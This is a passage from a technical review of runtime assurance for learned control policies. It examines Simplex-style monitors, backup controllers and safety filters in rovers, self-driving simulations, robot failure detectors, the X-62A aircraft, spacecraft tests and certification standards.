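- They imitated an attack by doubling the policy's speed limit from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved between the walls and the zones limited its speed several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

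The side zones have a flaw that these runs did not expose. The researchers kept the zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justify this by noting that the policy cannot command more than 1 metre per second. The safeguard therefore relies on the policy's speed limit, even though it is supposed to protect against faults in the policy, and the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run at double speed does not show that the side zones are wide enough.

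The rover's safe domain also runs Linux, in a stripped-down version without internet access. The researchers chose Linux for its sensor drivers and robot software. A Linux crash on the policy's side should leave the rover under control, but a Linux crash in the safe domain would not.

The researchers report no test in which they crashed or froze the policy's operating system while either machine was moving, although that is the fault that best justifies a hypervisor. They tested the pendulum with a push and the rover with obstacles and excessive speeds, all of which a monitor sharing the policy's operating system could also have handled. The argument that the protection survives a crash therefore depends on the hypervisor's design. Three of the study's seven authors work for or sit on the board of Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor, so an independent test would be valuable.

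### How much room delay leaves

Isolation keeps the backup running, but the backup must also act in time. In the one-variable system, the policy may keep control only while

|x| < 2e^(−T) − 1

T was originally the time between checks. More generally, it is the longest time a bad command can act before the backup's command replaces it, so it includes every delay between the sensor reading and the motor's response.

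If a monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and nothing else causes delay, the limit is 0.81. Another 0.1 seconds of delay doubles T and reduces the limit to 0.64, so the policy loses about a fifth of its working range. At T = ln 2, or about 0.69 seconds, which is the same time the crashed computer had, the limit reaches zero and the monitor could not leave the policy in charge even with the system exactly on target.

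The formula also limits how long a monitor can wait for a missing command. Suppose the policy should send a command every 0.1 seconds, and the motor holds the previous command until a new one arrives.

| Missed commands before the backup takes over | Longest time a bad command can act | Limit on \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 s | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.2 s | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.3 s | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 0.34 |
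| 6 | 0.7 s | None |

A monitor that waits longer before taking over avoids needless takeovers when a command is only slightly late, but it has to keep the policy closer to the target at all times. The worst delay determines how close the policy must stay, so a low average delay is not enough.

The backup's rule, u = −2x, works when it receives the current x. If the readings are more than about 0.6 seconds old, the backup keeps correcting errors that have already changed, and the swings around the target grow. Moving the backup to a protected domain does not help if its sensor data still pass through a slow domain.

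### What delay does to a driving policy

Su and colleagues measured how delay affects a policy trained to drive on a simulated highway. They trained the policy in the standard simulator, which pauses while the policy computes, and then tested it in a version where the traffic keeps moving during the delay.

They recorded how often the car left its lane and how its time to collision varied. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The table gives the 10th percentile of time to collision for constant delays and for random delays with the same average.

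| Average delay | Time to collision, fixed delay | Time to collision, random delay | Lane departure, fixed delay | Lane departure, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28.0 s | 28.0 s | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 s | 25.0 s | 17.6 s | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| 0.20 s | 16.9 s | 14.5 s | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 s | 11.7 s | 12.7 s | 0.54 | 0.28 |

A fixed delay of 0.10 seconds did little harm, but random delays with the same average brought the car much closer to other vehicles, probably because some of them were far longer. At 0.30 seconds, the fixed delay harmed lane keeping more than random delays did, perhaps because the random delays were often short enough for the policy to correct its course. Testing with one fixed delay would therefore be a poor substitute for testing with the delays of a real computer.

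Su and colleagues prefer to keep a policy that drives faster and switch to a simpler controller when an output is late. They warn that a policy trained to expect delays would have to drive slowly and brake early all the time in case one occurred.

### A switch triggered by a clock

The switch is a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. At the start of each cycle, it selects a time limit and an alternative controller and starts a clock. The policy chooses the action if the observation arrives before the limit; otherwise, the alternative controller takes over. That controller keeps control for at least a set number of cycles, then returns it to the policy once a condition on the road situation holds.

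The experiment used two rule-based alternatives and two time limits, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, which gives four settings. To compare them, Su and colleagues converted the automaton into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the available choices and the probability of each outcome. The conversion keeps the designer's decisions as choices and replaces each timing condition with the probability that it holds. For example, the model assumes that delays follow an approximately exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 seconds. The condition "the observation arrives within 0.1 seconds" then becomes a probability of

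1 − e^(−0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.39

The other probabilities came from simulated driving. A program then searched for the best random mix of the four settings. The designer can give the program hard limits, such as a maximum probability of leaving the lane, and a formula for weighing the remaining goals against each other.

With this distribution, the observation misses the 0.1-second limit in 61% of cycles and the 0.2-second limit in 37%. When a rule-based controller takes over, it keeps control for some time, so the results depend heavily on these controllers.

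Su and colleagues tested the chosen mix in the highway simulator at several average delays. At each delay, they counted a time to collision as low if it was below the 10th percentile for the policy alone, so the policy's own share of low readings is 0.100 by definition.

| Average delay | Low time to collision, with switch | Lane departure, policy alone | Lane departure, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|
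| 0.10 s | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| 0.20 s | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.172 |
| 0.30 s | 0.013 | 0.285 | 0.357 |

With a delay of 0.30 seconds, the switch cut the share of low time-to-collision readings from 0.100 to about 0.013, but the probability of leaving the lane rose from 0.285 to about 0.357. With a delay of 0.10 seconds, it did not improve time to collision and made lane departures more than six times as likely. The car kept a longer distance from the vehicle ahead at every delay, but the switch appears to do more harm than good when delays are this short.

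The ratio also overstates the improvement at 0.30 seconds, because "low" there means below 12.7 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to brake. Su and colleagues do not report collisions, so the experiment does not show whether the reduction in close approaches outweighs the increase in lane departures.

The trade-off arises because the two alternative controllers base their decisions only on the distance and time to collision. They protect the car from vehicles ahead but do little to keep it in its lane, and better switching times cannot fix that. The problem was already visible in the analysis, where no mix of the four settings could bring the modelled probability of lane departure below 0.164 at an average delay of 0.20 seconds. The policy alone left its lane with a probability of 0.115 in simulation.

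A simple, rule-based controller is therefore not necessarily safe. It protects only against the dangers its designer included, and it can be worse than a late policy at everything else. A Simplex backup has to meet a stricter standard, because its designer would have to prove lane keeping and distance safe together before calling both safe. Su and colleagues did not attempt such a proof for their secondary controllers. They treat the quality of these controllers as a limit of the evaluation and note that such controllers may not be easy to design or tune.

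They state other limits too. The policy and its simulated highway are a single case, and delays would matter less on a slower machine or to a policy trained to allow for elapsed time. The decision process also assumes that the chance of a delay does not depend on earlier ones. In a real computer, a busy processor or a full queue can delay many outputs in a row, which is when the alternative would have to drive longest. Varying the model's probabilities by up to 15% hardly changed the typical results, but that test does not cover clustered delays.

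The basic switch has two weaknesses that a timer alone cannot fix. First, after the time limit passes, the alternative controller still waits for the observation before it acts, so the design handles late data but not data that never arrive. Second, the switch responds only to lateness, so a dangerous command that arrives on time goes straight to the car, and a late command triggers the switch without any check that the alternative controller can still recover from the car's current state.

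## Can the monitor detect the danger?

Even a backup that is ready in time does nothing until the monitor switches to it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the monitor as watching the state of the machine, so the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor receives the true state. For a balancing rod, angle sensors measure the state almost directly. For a car, the state includes the positions of all nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which software has to estimate from camera images and laser readings.

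The cheapest design gives the monitor the same estimates that the policy uses. If the perception network misses a parked lorry, the policy computes that the road is empty and accelerates, and the monitor computes an ample gap and approves the command. This is a common-mode failure, because a single fault makes both the policy and the monitor fail.

Small errors are easier to handle. In the one-variable system, if the reading of x can be wrong by at most 0.1, the designer can lower the switching threshold from 0.81 to 0.71. But if the reading stays at 0 while the system drifts past 1, no threshold helps. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of radio networks, argues that known guarantees assume the monitor's error is either zero or random. Neither assumption holds when an attacker corrupts the monitor's inputs.

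One response is to look for faults in the perception system itself. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organises diagnostic information in a graph and gives algorithms, some with guarantees, that use it to detect and identify faults. Another response is to give the monitor its own detector, simple enough to analyse.

### A detector with a proven range

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) take the second approach. Their "mission layer" is Apollo, a complete self-driving program that relies on neural networks. Their "safety layer" looks for obstacles with Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm without neural networks. They chose to guard against missed obstacles because official reports on four fatal crashes describe driving systems that failed to detect, or disregarded, something in the car's path.

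Depth Clustering uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams stacked at different angles. The algorithm works up a vertical column of points and computes the slope between each pair of neighbours. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright obstacle. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

When two beams hit the same upright obstacle, the slope goes from 0° on the road to some angle α between the last road point and the first obstacle point, and then to 90°. The two changes are α and 90° − α. At least one is 45° or more, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle. If only one beam hits, α must exceed 10° for the algorithm to detect the obstacle.

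These conditions, simplified to a straight line, give a rule that a person can check. The algorithm finds an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Bansal and colleagues also work out versions for leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small errors in the measured distance.

The rule leads to a safe top speed. Let D be the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. A car with speed v, reaction delay L and braking a can stop in time if

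vL + v²/2a ≤ D

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour) when the obstacle is the rear of a simulated saloon car, 0.75 metres high. They assume braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. These figures imply that detection is certain only within about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would need about 60 metres to stop. A LiDAR with more beams could raise the limit.

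The assumed delay is optimistic. In the paper's own measurements, the safety layer's two stages took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds, excluding any wait for new sensor data. A total delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit to 17.4 metres per second, and waiting another 100 milliseconds for the next scan lowers it to about 16.7.

Weather matters much more. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth, or 10 metres here, which lowers the safe speed to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 metre, so the beams fade before they reach the road and the detector cannot work. The car must therefore also measure visibility correctly, a problem the paper leaves to other research.

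### When the safety layer brakes

The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those in Apollo's list. If Apollo has missed one that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop. It also has to keep the car below the safe speed.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled sightings of obstacles that posed a collision risk and lay within the detector's stated limits. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes. This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, but successive sightings of the same vehicle are not independent,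 so the count is not enough to estimate a precise failure rate.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle from different distances and at different speeds. In some, they deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output. Below 17.7 metres per second, the safety layer then produced the same outcomes as full braking from the start. Above that speed, it resulted in more collisions than full braking, as the calculation predicts.

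### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away, but not a car that crosses the road or approaches head-on. It also assumes that every beam returns from the first solid thing it hits, which very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent. The proof applies to the step that separates obstacles from road. Depth Clustering's later steps, which group the points and filter out false detections, have no such proof, and a fault in them could still discard a real obstacle.

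The safety layer does not classify the obstacles it finds, and avoiding a collision doesn't require it to. But it offers no protection when safety depends on classification. If the policy misreads a red light, the safety layer does not intervene, because there is no undetected obstacle in the road.

Perception Simplex also does not evaluate how the policy responds to an obstacle that Apollo has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until Apollo detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and the safety layer cannot determine whether it is. By the same rule, if Apollo had detected the car ahead, Perception Simplex would not stop the policy that only accelerated. Catching that fault requires a monitor that also checks the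 commands.

### Asking for another action before overriding

Braking to a full stop for every missed obstacle is drastic. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues have the safety layer first send its constraints, such as the obstacle's location, to the learned software and request a new action. If the new action passes the safety check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes.

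Their proof needs three assumptions:

- **Sound checking.** Any action that the check accepts really does satisfy the safety constraints. The check may reject some safe actions.
- **A way out.** The safety layer has a recoverable set, and the car starts in it.
- **Valid conditions.** The safety software operates within its stated limits, so that the other two assumptions hold.

The final action is the policy's original action, its revised action, or the safety layer's own action. Either of the policy's actions is used only if the check accepts it, so it is safe by the first assumption. The safety layer's action is safe by the second assumption.

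This argument covers only one step. For a whole run, the check must also reject any action that takes the car out of the recoverable set. The theorem does not state this requirement, and the F1/10 car's monitor failed to meet it. The request also takes time, so the safety layer must stop waiting while braking can still prevent the collision.

### When the safeguard may use learned information

Perception Simplex sometimes brakes for an obstacle in the next lane because it has no information about lane positions. A neural network can find lane markings, but designers normally don't let a safeguard use unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread, and use it to work out when an exception is acceptable.

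The safety layer may use a learned output if neither that output nor the obstacle detector depends on the other, directly or indirectly. Lane detection qualifies in the system studied. An image-cleaning program that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one fault in it could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer. The rule also excludes outputs computed from the detector's results, which would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

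Suppose a lane-detection fault leads to a wrong driving decision with probability f₁, and an obstacle-detection fault does so with probability f₂. If both are present, the decision is right only if neither spreads, so the probability of a wrong one is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = 0.5, this probability is 0.6. Perception Simplex blocks the obstacle fault, which reduces the probability to 0.2. If the safety layer uses the lane estimates, a lane fault can also mislead it, with probability f₃. The overall probability is then f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃, which is 0.24 if f₃ = 0.1.

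| Faulty component | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detector only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Obstacle detector only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The zeros in the second row are the guarantee, and the new link preserves them. However, a lane fault can introduce a failure mode that Perception Simplex doesn't have, although Bansal and colleagues say it introduces none. If the network misses a lorry in the car's own lane and also places the lane boundary too far to one side, Perception Simplex would brake, but the new safety layer could assign the lorry to the next lane and only release the throttle.

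It therefore matters how often the two faults coincide. In the test system, lane and obstacle estimates both came from a single driving network that used the same cameras and LiDAR. The graph has no arrow from one output to the other, but that does not make their faults statistically independent, because low sun could spoil both at once.

### The evaluation of Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane estimates in the CARLA simulator. They compared the driving network alone, the network with Perception Simplex, and the network with a safety layer that also used these estimates. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

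| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane estimates | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane under any design, so that test measured needless braking. Lane estimates prevented much of this braking, but the car still took almost 50% longer than it did with the unprotected network. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected car completed the route, because each run ended once the car had stopped.

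The driving network could not accept constraints, so the request for a new action was tested in another simulator, nuPlan, with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane. The planner sometimes began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone, which left time to revise the path. The two links have not yet been tested together. Ten runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

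### Monitors that estimate whether the policy is failing

For many tasks, nobody can define safety as a distance or a height. A robot that folds the lids of a box should not bend them, but it is hard to write a formula that detects bending. In the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) instead looks for signs that a policy is failing or about to fail.

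His first detector checks whether the policy's successive plans agree. The policies in his tests predict 16 actions at a time, carry out the first 4 or 8, and then predict again, so each plan overlaps the next. If the first plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next on the right, something may be wrong. A single pair of plans can differ by chance, so the detector samples many plans each time and measures how far their distribution has shifted. It adds up these shifts over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

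A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. The second detector therefore uses GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, to check from video of the run whether the robot is making progress. Replies took 14 seconds on average, which Agia argues is acceptable because such failures develop slowly.

The combined system, Sentinel, detected over 97% of failures across the tests. In the real-world test, a mobile robot tried to push a chair under a table and failed in 10 of 20 runs.

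| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Unfamiliar input was a poor sign of failure. When two simulated arms closed boxes of unfamiliar shapes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but detectors that compared the current view with earlier ones raised an alarm in every run. The plan-consistency detector caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes.

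These policies learned by copying demonstrations. A reinforcement learning policy that outputs one action at a time has no overlapping plans to compare, so the first detector does not transfer to it directly. *SMARLA* (2023) proposes a monitor designed for deep reinforcement learning. The monitor groups similar states and uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to estimate the probability of a safety violation before one occurs.

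### How much warning the alarm gives

The alarm times in the table are measured from the start of each attempt, so they do not show how much warning the alarm gave before the damage. Agia says his system detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. A backup needs a minimum warning time, so an alarm at 9.6 seconds is too late if the chair tipped over at 9 seconds.

A low average detection time can also mislead, because a detector can achieve one by raising an alarm at once in every run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out. Newer evaluations measure from the failure itself. For *FailureSpot* (2026), people reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) measures the delay from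 the marked start of a failure to the alarm, including computing time. Even a measurement from the start of the failure doesn't establish that a backup could still have prevented the harm.

### Why a detection rate is weaker than a guarantee

The statistical guarantee these monitors offer is a limit on false alarms. In the surgical study, the researchers recorded the highest warning score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest of the 19. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the top score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the threshold. With ten successful runs, the number Agia had for the real robot, the same argument can only limit the chance to 1 in 11.

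The calculation doesn't use failed runs, so it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. Agia notes that such a guarantee would need data from failures as well. Even then, it would apply only to failures like those in the data. His plan-consistency detector did well on erratic behaviour but caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly failed by making no progress.

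The false-alarm limit also depends on stable conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) states that the limit does not strictly hold in deployment, because successive measurements are related and because wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings alter the data. A policy is also more likely to fail under these conditions.

Perception Simplex claims to detect every obstacle above a certain height, within its stated conditions. By contrast, a monitor with a 97% detection rate misses 3 failures in 100 even when conditions match the tests, and those 3 may all be of one dangerous type.

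A detection rate may still be the best evidence available when nobody can write down the safety condition. Human judgement then enters through the choice of calibration examples. Agia excluded successful runs with unacceptable behaviour from his calibration data, because a monitor calibrated on runs that damaged the box would treat damage as normal. Designers can also combine the methods, using a proven detector for collisions and a statistical monitor for damage that they can't define with a formula.

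### The cost of a missed danger and of a needless stop

A lower threshold catches more failures but stops the machine more often for no reason. If q is the probability of danger, C the cost of a missed danger and S the cost of a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when qC exceeds (1 − q)S, which means

q > S / (S + C)

If a crash costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, the machine should stop once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%.

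When failures are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor catches every failure but raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, as Sentinel did with the chair. In 10,000 runs it will raise 10 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A robot arm can pause at each alarm, but people who have to restart it a hundred times for every real failure may well switch the monitor off.

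A needless stop on a motorway can cause a crash, so S is much larger there than in an empty car park, and the threshold should be higher.

A milder first response makes false alarms less disruptive, so the designer can have the system respond to weaker evidence. Synergistic Simplex, for example, releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane. If the evidence grows stronger, the car still has to brake while there is room to stop.

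## Evidence from aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried a learned policy.

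### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours, according to a Lockheed Martin release published by ASDNews as *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023). DARPA (2023), the US military research agency behind the tests, reported no major issues but some differences from simulation. The adversaries in these tests were simulated, and the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* confirms that the company's contribution to the X-62A dogfights included extensive reinforcement learning.

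The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The protection also disengages the agent automatically when it trips, so a flight could include several trips without the pilot touching the switch. The official announcements give the numbers of flights, hours and lines of code, but not the number of trips, which would be the most useful figure for judging both the agents and the safeguard.

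The flight hours are also few. By the 3/n rule, 17 hours without a failure would support only the claim that failures occur less than once every six hours. Fortune (2024) reported about two dozen further AI dogfights between September 2023 and May 2024.

The X-62A flights give stronger support to another claim, that containment lets developers change a policy without repeating the safety work. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips made it possible to update an agent and fly it again within hours. This applies the reasoning of the Simplex proof, since the limits do not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. However, the trips hand control to a person, so the flights provide little evidence about a backup that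 must keep flying the aircraft and eventually land it with nobody on board.

The test conditions were narrow too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A lacked, including real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. The HAVE HEAT tests added a live infrared sensor, which an AI agent used to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A companion programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. The Aviationist (2026) reports tests of missile-evasion software on the same aircraft, again with pilots who can disengage it. It is unclear whether the agents in these newer tests were trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests are weaker evidence about such policies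 than the dogfights.

Sweden's tests were smaller. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), a repost of the manufacturer's release, describes three flights in which Centaur, an agent made by the defence company Helsing, manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter in long-range combat exercises and signalled when the pilot should fire. In the third flight, on 3 June 2025, the opponent was a crewed Gripen D, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. A safety pilot was on board to take over, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. The claim that Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning comes from Helsing's website, as cited in GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. The flights show that the integration works, but three flights reported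 by the companies that sell the products are not enough to establish a failure rate.

### A filter under deliberate attack

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. The team asked a pilot to try to break the limits, because a safeguard that never has to act shows little about how well it works. They flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024.

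Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, it predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately. The smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path, including whether the turn ends safely, gives a number h. The filter then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The positive constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. With β = 1, the backup's share λ is 5% at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and 100% at h = 0. If the pilot is pushing towards the altitude floor and commands a load of 0.4 g while the backup commands 1.4 g, the aircraft receives a command of about 0.77 g at h = 1.

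Unlike the mixture in CogRun, this one has a safety proof. At h = 0 the backup has full control, and the definition of h guarantees that it can keep the aircraft within its limits from there. Guardrails also does not have to solve an optimisation program, so it cannot fail to find a solution in time.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The filter kept the aircraft within both limits. It also kept the aircraft out of a forbidden airspace while the pilot repeatedly rolled towards it. Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is slightly generous, because the measured load exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. They had limited only the commanded load, assuming that the aircraft's response would never overshoot the command, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated.

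When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the backup's share of control rose and fell. A lower β or a more forceful backup would reduce this, but would take more control away from the pilot. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Speed was not among the limits, and the filter's model left out the equation for it. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point flying without wind, so the proof covers a much simpler aircraft than the one that flew.

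These flights are the most informative of the group because the safeguard had to act in nearly all of them. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety technology, so a repeat by an independent team would be useful. The flights also used a human pilot, not a learned policy. The proof holds regardless of who issues the commands, but a network can jump between extreme commands faster than a human pilot can, which could make overshoots worse. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but in a simulation of the X-62A.

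### A takeover on the space station

An automatic takeover from a learned policy has happened in orbit. On 27 May 2025, a policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to move around the International Space Station. The experiment lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*).

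The policy took Astrobee's speeds and its errors in position and orientation as input, and commanded a force and a torque. The robot's existing software converted these into fan settings. The team had replaced only the control step, so the robot's ordinary controller was still available.

The first docking attempt failed. The position error exceeded a limit set for the policy, and the software automatically switched to the ordinary controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the policy docked the robot while the radio link was down.

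Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from the data, but they suspect that the robot had misjudged its own position. If so, the recovery is less reassuring, because the backup controller relies on the same position estimate. The backup only had to hold the robot still inside a cabin, a task that tolerates some position error. If it had needed to steer past an obstacle, the same error could have caused a collision. The monitor also checked only the size of the error, not whether the backup could still recover. This one successful takeover shows that the switch can work on a real spacecraft, but not that it will work for other faults.

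The policy had no performance advantage to justify the risk. It drifted more than the ordinary controller in simulation and performed worse in the undocking manoeuvre, though it stayed within the limits for success. The researchers present the flight as a feasibility demonstration and leave verifiable safety guarantees to future work.

### A satellite that can safely switch off

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, has an easier fallback. If a controller behaves incorrectly, the satellite can switch it off and send no commands, because the solar panels covering its four long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles.

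In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to turn the InnoCube satellite to a given orientation using three reaction wheels, which rotate the satellite by spinning in the opposite direction. The policy first ran in orbit on 30 October 2025. A "Safety Cage" clipped its commands to limits on the wheels' speed and torque. A separate monitoring module disabled the controller if any limit was exceeded, including a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second. Experiments could last no more than 15 minutes.

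The team also retrained the policy because of the limits. The first version had learned without a limit on rotation rate and could have exceeded the allowed rate on large turns, so the team added a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. The retrained version triggered no interventions.

The satellite differed from the simulator in ways that would be hard to predict. After being switched on, a wheel could ignore commands for up to 20 seconds, and its speed sensor sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In one series of seven turns, the policy settled within one degree of the target every time, but it took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. InnoCube's conventional controller settled within one degree in only three of seven turns, but its designers had needed an accuracy of just 17 degrees, so the comparison is weak evidence of which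 method is better.

Djebko and colleagues describe 16 turns in detail. If the turns were independent, 16 without an intervention would only support an intervention rate below about 17% per turn, with 95% confidence. The experiments also never tested the emergency shutdown on a misbehaving policy in orbit. A deliberate test, such as uploading a policy that spins the satellite too fast, would have revealed more about the Safety Cage than additional successful turns, although an operator might reasonably refuse to risk the satellite.

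Researchers can run such tests more cheaply on the ground. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones as stand-ins for spacecraft. Their learned controllers had to inspect an object while runtime assurance enforced limits on position and speed. The experiment tested a learned policy together with runtime assurance on real hardware, but air, gravity and drone motors make drones move differently from spacecraft in orbit.

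### Cars and legged robots

The evidence for cars is further from real use. The driving designs in earlier sections ran in simulators, on recorded sensor data or on a tenth-scale racing car. Legged robots have come closer to real use, since CogRun walked through real forests, but a fall there endangers far fewer people than a car crash on a motorway.

Crash statistics from driverless taxis can't show by themselves how well the planner and its checker each work, because they measure the whole vehicle. A low crash rate could come from a good planner that seldom needs its checker or from a poor one that the checker constantly corrects. Telling these cases apart would require companies to publish how often the checker overruled the planner, how often it was right to do so, and how often it missed a danger.

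### What certifiers accept

Certifiers have to decide how much evidence a developer must provide for the policy when a verified monitor guards it. The main texts differ on this.

| Text | Status | Can a monitor lower the demands on the learned part? |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance for aircraft | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 | Yes, if the monitor, switch and backup meet the required level of assurance |
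| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Second issue in 2024; proposed regulatory text in late 2025 | Partly, to cover risk that remains after other safety work |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, on machine learning in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 | Through the general aircraft rules on independent functions |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification, not yet a full standard | Through the general car-safety rules on independent parts |
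| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Third edition in 2023 | Yes, if the developer can justify it in a safety case |

ASTM F3269 comes closest to adopting Simplex. It describes a complex function that is not fully assured, protected by a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and the developer concentrates assurance on these protective parts. The standard is a voluntary industry one, and an aviation authority still has to accept it for a particular aircraft.

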